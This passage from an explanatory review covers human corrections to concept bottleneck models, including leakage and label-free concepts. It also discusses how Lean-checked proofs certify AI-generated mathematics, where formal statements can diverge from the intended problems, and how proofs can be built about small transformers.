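Furby and colleagues found that people's changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, both among the skin specialists and among players with the worse Blackjack model. But the model's answers improved only for the worse Blackjack model, and otherwise stayed as good as before or got worse. Furby and colleagues infer that people and models rely on different concepts, so people correct the ones they care about, which hardly affect the model's answer. Only 14 of the specialists' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, which supports this. Leakage is another possible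 cause, since each correction overwrites a graded score, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

### Predicting the model

People also change concepts to find out how a model works. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the person moved a concept's slider once, to nearly 0 or 1. They counted everything else, such as moving the slider part of the way or back and forth, as exploration.

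| | Error corrections | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Skin specialists | 48 | 45 |
| Blackjack, accurate model | 11 | 73 |
| Blackjack, worse model | 72 | 87 |

Players with an accurate model had little to correct and mostly explored. People generally made fewer changes as the studies went on, except where the Blackjack models got concepts wrong. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that people had learned how the model behaves and no longer needed to experiment. They acknowledge that fading novelty could explain some of the decline.

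Neither paper reports a direct test of this kind of understanding, in which people predict the model's answer without seeing it. Furby and colleagues instead used a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations. Blackjack players who saw no concepts gave an average score of 0.74 with the accurate model and 0.71 with the worse one. The groups that saw concepts gave between 0.74 and 0.78, so concepts made little difference to the ratings. Earlier studies did ask people to predict models' answers, but researchers interpret the results differently. Bogani and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Abhimanyu Dubey and others as evidence that concept explanations help with prediction, while Furby and colleagues cite it as one where concept explanations did worse than the alternatives. Both could be right if concept explanations help but the alternatives help more.

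The display in the sparrow study would have made prediction difficult in any case, because the boxes were either blue or grey but the model used graded scores. Even a person who had worked out the weights perfectly would sometimes predict the wrong species. In the simplified example, the scores −0.2, 0.6 and −0.8 give grey, blue and grey boxes and the answer "Le Conte's". Scores of −0.9, 0.9 and −0.1 give the same three colours, but the total is 1.35 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 2.05, and the answer is "Savannah". The instructions warned participants that the same colours could lead to different answers.

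Sliders like those in the Blackjack study show the graded values, but Bogani and colleagues object that it's unclear what a value of 0.6 means for a concept that is simply true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is a ten. A model that used only on/off values would avoid both difficulties, but it would lose whatever accuracy came from leakage and any genuine information about the detector's uncertainty.

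### Trust after seeing the concepts

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people gave the same answer as the model. Specialists agreed with it on 81.8% of the photographs where they left the sliders alone, though it was right about only 70% of the set, which suggests that they trusted it too much. Where they moved the sliders, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that moving the sliders helps people adjust their trust to the model's true accuracy. But the specialists could equally have moved the sliders because they already disagreed with the model.

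In the Blackjack study, agreement with the model was 86.7% when players made changes and 77.1% when they did not. But the higher figure counts agreement with any answer the model gave, before or after the changes, so these players had several chances to agree. Players can also raise agreement without trusting the model, by moving the sliders until it recommends the move they already had in mind.

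Bogani and colleagues used a questionnaire with eight statements and found no significant overall difference between the groups. When they left out people who never clicked, answers to one statement differed in both studies. People who had changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to say that the system could outperform a novice. A separate analysis of the sparrows covered cases where the model's answer was right but some of its concepts were wrong. The odds that people accepted the answer fell by about 28% for each wrong concept when the concepts were fixed, but didn't fall when people could change them. Neither trend was clear by itself, although the difference between them was significant (p = 0.042). A visible mistake is plausibly less off-putting when people can fix it and find that the answer stays the same, but the evidence is thin.

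### When another model chooses the concepts

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work, since every image needs a label for every concept. Label-free concept bottleneck models use pretrained models to do the labelling instead. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yue Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write factual sentences about each category and used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to match the sentences to images. They reported accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks.

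*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar procedure to chest X-rays. GPT-4o proposes concepts, and a program discards any that are longer than 50 characters, too close in meaning to a diagnosis or another concept, or not similar enough to any training image. A medical version of CLIP then scores how well each remaining concept matches each X-ray. The program splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and X-rays in the high group count as having the concept. It makes this split even if the concept doesn't divide the X-rays in a medically sensible way. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes another approach, which finds concepts before naming them, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders, and then trains detectors on up to 500 active images for each concept.

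A label-free model may look just like the sparrow model to its user, with the same boxes and equally readable names, but no person decided which images have the concept. Marra and colleagues point out that such models can inherit mismatches in meaning from the pretrained models used to build them. If CLIP tends to match the phrase "striped chest" with brown birds in grass, the detector will learn the same association and still score very well on CLIP's labels.

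In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone corrects such a model. They made pictures of two types of cartoon robot, using a known rule that determines the type from body parts, such as the shape of the feet and whether the robot has knees. They trained concept bottleneck models on five sets of concepts, then replaced every uncertain score with the label that the dataset counts as correct. An ordinary network without concepts was right 88% of the time.

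| Source of the concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| What people would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A language model's suggestions | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Correcting the concepts made the first two models better and the three automated ones worse. Skirzyński and colleagues then rounded the automated models' own concept scores to on or off. This changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on leakage, which any correction destroyed. Three more elaborate designs also mostly lost accuracy on the automated concepts, except for one that hardly reacted to corrections. The same drop appeared on two real datasets.

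A user of a label-free model can therefore spot a wrong concept, correct it, and get a worse answer as a result. The rounding test doesn't need human labels, so developers could run it before they let people correct a model.

The second row of the table shows a different limit. The sample from which people would have listed the concepts contained only six of the ten kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. With every concept corrected, the model's predictions were correct for 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest. None of the listed foot concepts applies to an unfamiliar foot, so "absent" is correct for each, and a person who checks them one by one will find no mistake.

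Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model make the corrections. It answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, as did a simulated human expert. But the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect ones would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the body parts, while the language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that the detector most often got wrong. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the language model's corrections helped more than the expert's.

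## Machine-checked proofs of answers and of networks

A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, whereas a person has to look at the bird to check a model's score for "striped chest". In 2026, AI models wrote many such proofs for research problems. The program checks a proof without any information about the network that produced it, so people can rely on the result even if they can't explain the network. Researchers have also proved statements about networks themselves, and an explanation of the network makes those proofs much shorter.

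### A proof in Lean

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Much recent AI work uses one called Lean. This is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement that, for any natural numbers m and n, if both are even, then m + n is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The third line therefore takes a number a with m = a + a, and the fourth takes a number b with n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number that equals m + n when added to itself, and uses an automatic procedure called omega to prove the arithmetic.

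When a network writes the proof, it receives a list of what it may assume and what it still has to prove, and proposes the next line. If it proposes a + 1 in the last line instead of a + b, the arithmetic fails and Lean rejects the line. The network can then try again, and a search program can pursue several attempts at once. Bad proposals waste computing time, but they don't get a false proof accepted.

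A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so readers need to trust the kernel and the axioms but not the network or omega. They should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. They still have to read the statement and know the definitions behind it. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, so a theorem about differences may not mean what a newcomer expects.

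### From olympiad problems to research

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, used this kind of feedback to train a network. A language model proposed proof steps, a tree search explored them, and each proof that Lean accepted became training material. To get enough problems, the company used another model to translate about a million informal problems into many millions of Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, since a valid proof of the wrong statement was still useful for training. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

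At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Their 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

Two years later, on 1 August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten research problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the AI system produced the arguments and OpenAI staff helped to formalise them.

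On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and often related papers or alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

### Which manuscripts anyone has checked

About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in October, and Infobae still gave that figure on 29 November in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

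One of the best-supported results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model produced a claimed proof that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the proof is in Lean and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than what was intended. For the formalised results as a whole, Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

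The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Errors could spread the same way elsewhere. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results from the release, which were also unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

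Outside checking has otherwise been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half of the total. Readers have only the written argument for those, and even when there is a Lean proof, they still have to compare the formal statement with the problem.

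### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone asks a model for the smallest whole number whose square is greater than 50. The answer is 8, but the model says 7 and supplies a Lean proof of this statement:

```
theorem answer (n : ℕ) (h : n * n > 50) : n ≥ 7
```

The proof is valid, because every number whose square is greater than 50 is at least 8 and therefore at least 7. But the statement only rules out numbers below 7. It doesn't establish that 7 works, and 7 fails because its square is 49. A correct translation would also require the square of the answer to be greater than 50, and Lean would then reject any proof for 7.

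Formal versions of real problems have sometimes failed to match the originals. One participant in a Lean users' forum discussion of an AI system's olympiad solutions (Zulip Chat Archive, 2022) objected that a formal version was weaker than the original because "there was no proof that 19 worked". Lean's package index, Reservoir, lists a version of a widely used set of competition problems "with corrections to formalizations".

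Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one, so a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The paper presents a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When ChatGPT was asked to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

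Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result uses a somewhat different calculation and needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker and doesn't certify the paper's bound.

The researchers don't say the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the written proof doesn't faithfully explain the Lean proof, even if both are correct.

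Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder, in general, than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for every program. This rules out a method that works for all texts, but people can still compare one paper with its code, as the researchers did here.

### Translating an explanation back

If a formal record already exists, a program can check a verbal explanation of it by translating the explanation back. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, tried this at J.P. Morgan with certificates about financial workflows. A certificate might record that a process can go from "KYCVerification" (checking a customer's identity) through "SanctionsScreening" to "CollateralCheck". One network explains the certificate in English. A second network sees only the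 explanation and reconstructs the certificate, and an ordinary program compares the result with the original:

soundness = facts in both certificates ÷ facts in the reconstruction

coverage = facts in both certificates ÷ facts in the original

If the facts are just the three steps and the explanation replaces "CollateralCheck" with another step, soundness and coverage are both 2/3. If the explanation instead omits the last step, soundness can still be 1 while coverage is 2/3. The table shows how many of 420 explanations led to a reconstruction with no wrong facts.

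| Method | No wrong facts |
|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single setting | 61.7% |
| Trained networks, best setting for each type of certificate | 78.6% |
| Trained networks, with some explanations chosen from 37 settings by coverage | 90.0% |
| Best pair of large language models, one attempt | 76.1% |

Selection among several attempts explains the lead over the language models, whose answers weren't selected this way. When the researchers left some sentence patterns out of training, the result fell from 90.0% to 82.4%. Nearly half of the failures put a real step in the wrong role, such as using a step from one part of a proof in another.

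Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound because the second network makes mistakes on about 3.6% of faithful explanations. But it can also guess the right certificate from an unclear explanation, which would inflate the figure. The two networks trained together, and choosing the explanations that the second one reconstructs best could favour such guesses. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out this kind of adaptation. The people who run the workflows found the explanations understandable, but no formal study has tested whether readers draw the right conclusions from them.

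### Does a certified answer need a symbolic checker?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that neural networks should work with symbolic checkers when people can write down the rules, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and mistakes have serious consequences. In their design, no answer reaches the user without passing the checker. If the network's answer fails, the network gets a list of the broken rules and tries again. If it keeps failing, a conventional solver takes over.

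Their main evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a network that learns the rules from examples, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles after trying 4,096 candidate solutions for each. These figures don't show that a better network would fail, but Kong and colleagues also make an argument that would apply even to a network that is right 99.9% of the time. They argue that average accuracy can't guarantee that a particular answer is correct, so users still wouldn't know which answer in a thousand was wrong.

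Their test for refuting the argument is therefore odd. They would give up their position if a purely neural system broke the rules on fewer than 1% of unfamiliar puzzles. Such a system would be more accurate than today's, but it still wouldn't certify any particular answer.

Sudoku also gives little reason to include the network. By the paper's figures, a conventional solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, while a network takes about 10 milliseconds, over 200 times as long. The network is useful mainly for reading the digits from a picture. If it misreads one, the solver may produce a certified solution to a different puzzle, much as the ambulance correctly applied its rule to a wrongly grounded "pedestrian".

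The case is stronger in mathematics, where finding a proof can be very hard but checking it is comparatively easy. But no solver can always take over. Kong and colleagues cite a system that proved 95.08% of a set of competition problems, with Lean checking every step, but left nearly 5% unproved. They also cite a program-writing system that reached 91% with feedback from tests, though a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

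They argue against using language models as checkers because a model would sometimes accept a wrong answer. They accept using a model to translate a problem into Lean, because the kernel still checks the proof. The kernel can't check the translation, though, and Marra and colleagues point out that a guarantee covers what the user wants only if the formal specification captures it. The argument therefore holds for answers to formal questions, but someone still has to check that the formal question matches what the user wants to know.

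### Proofs that nobody has followed

A certified proof shows that a theorem is true, which is enough for someone who only needs the theorem, but it doesn't show how the network found it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

Mathematicians usually also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a valid proof can be too long to help them do so. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean version has about a million lines and the written version 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the formal version matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully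 understand" the written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

People can also find results in a proof that go beyond its formal statement. In December, outside researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's papers on the complexity of Boolean circuits also solved a harder problem than the one the model had been given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a New Scientist report.

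### Proofs about a network

The proofs described so far were written by networks, but a proof can also be about a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. Each proof combines a general argument on paper with a computer calculation on the network's weights.

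Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them, as with the 12,769 pairs in modular addition, proves exactly how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, so a proof has to cover many of them at once.

To do this, the researchers used their account of the mechanism. The network's one attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Suppose the largest number is 50, in first place, and the other three are at most 40. Suppose also that the weights show that smaller numbers always interfere less with the answer. If the network answers 50 when the other three are all 40, it must also answer 50 for every other choice of those three. One calculation then covers 41³, or 68,921, inputs. (The actual proofs need more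 cases, partly because the number in the last position also affects where the head attends.)

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the networks worked, but they usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy fell less when the proof described the network more faithfully.

Using an explanation of a network's mechanism to build a proof gives researchers another way to test the explanation. If the explanation is wrong, a valid proof still won't give a false guarantee, but the guarantee will be weak or the proof will need many more cases. If the explanation contains hidden computation that replaces the network's own, as with the flexible maps in causal abstraction, the proof would have to include that computation and would be longer.

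The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation describes a set of weights well except for 100 small errors, each of which moves a score up or down by 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But random errors have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. Later layers can amplify this bound and add errors of their own. If each of ten layers doubled it, the bound would grow to 1,024, and the guarantee would be useless even if the network never made a mistake.

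A proof about a large language model would also need a formal statement of what the model should do. The largest of four numbers is easy to define formally, but nobody has written a definition of a helpful answer that a proof could use.
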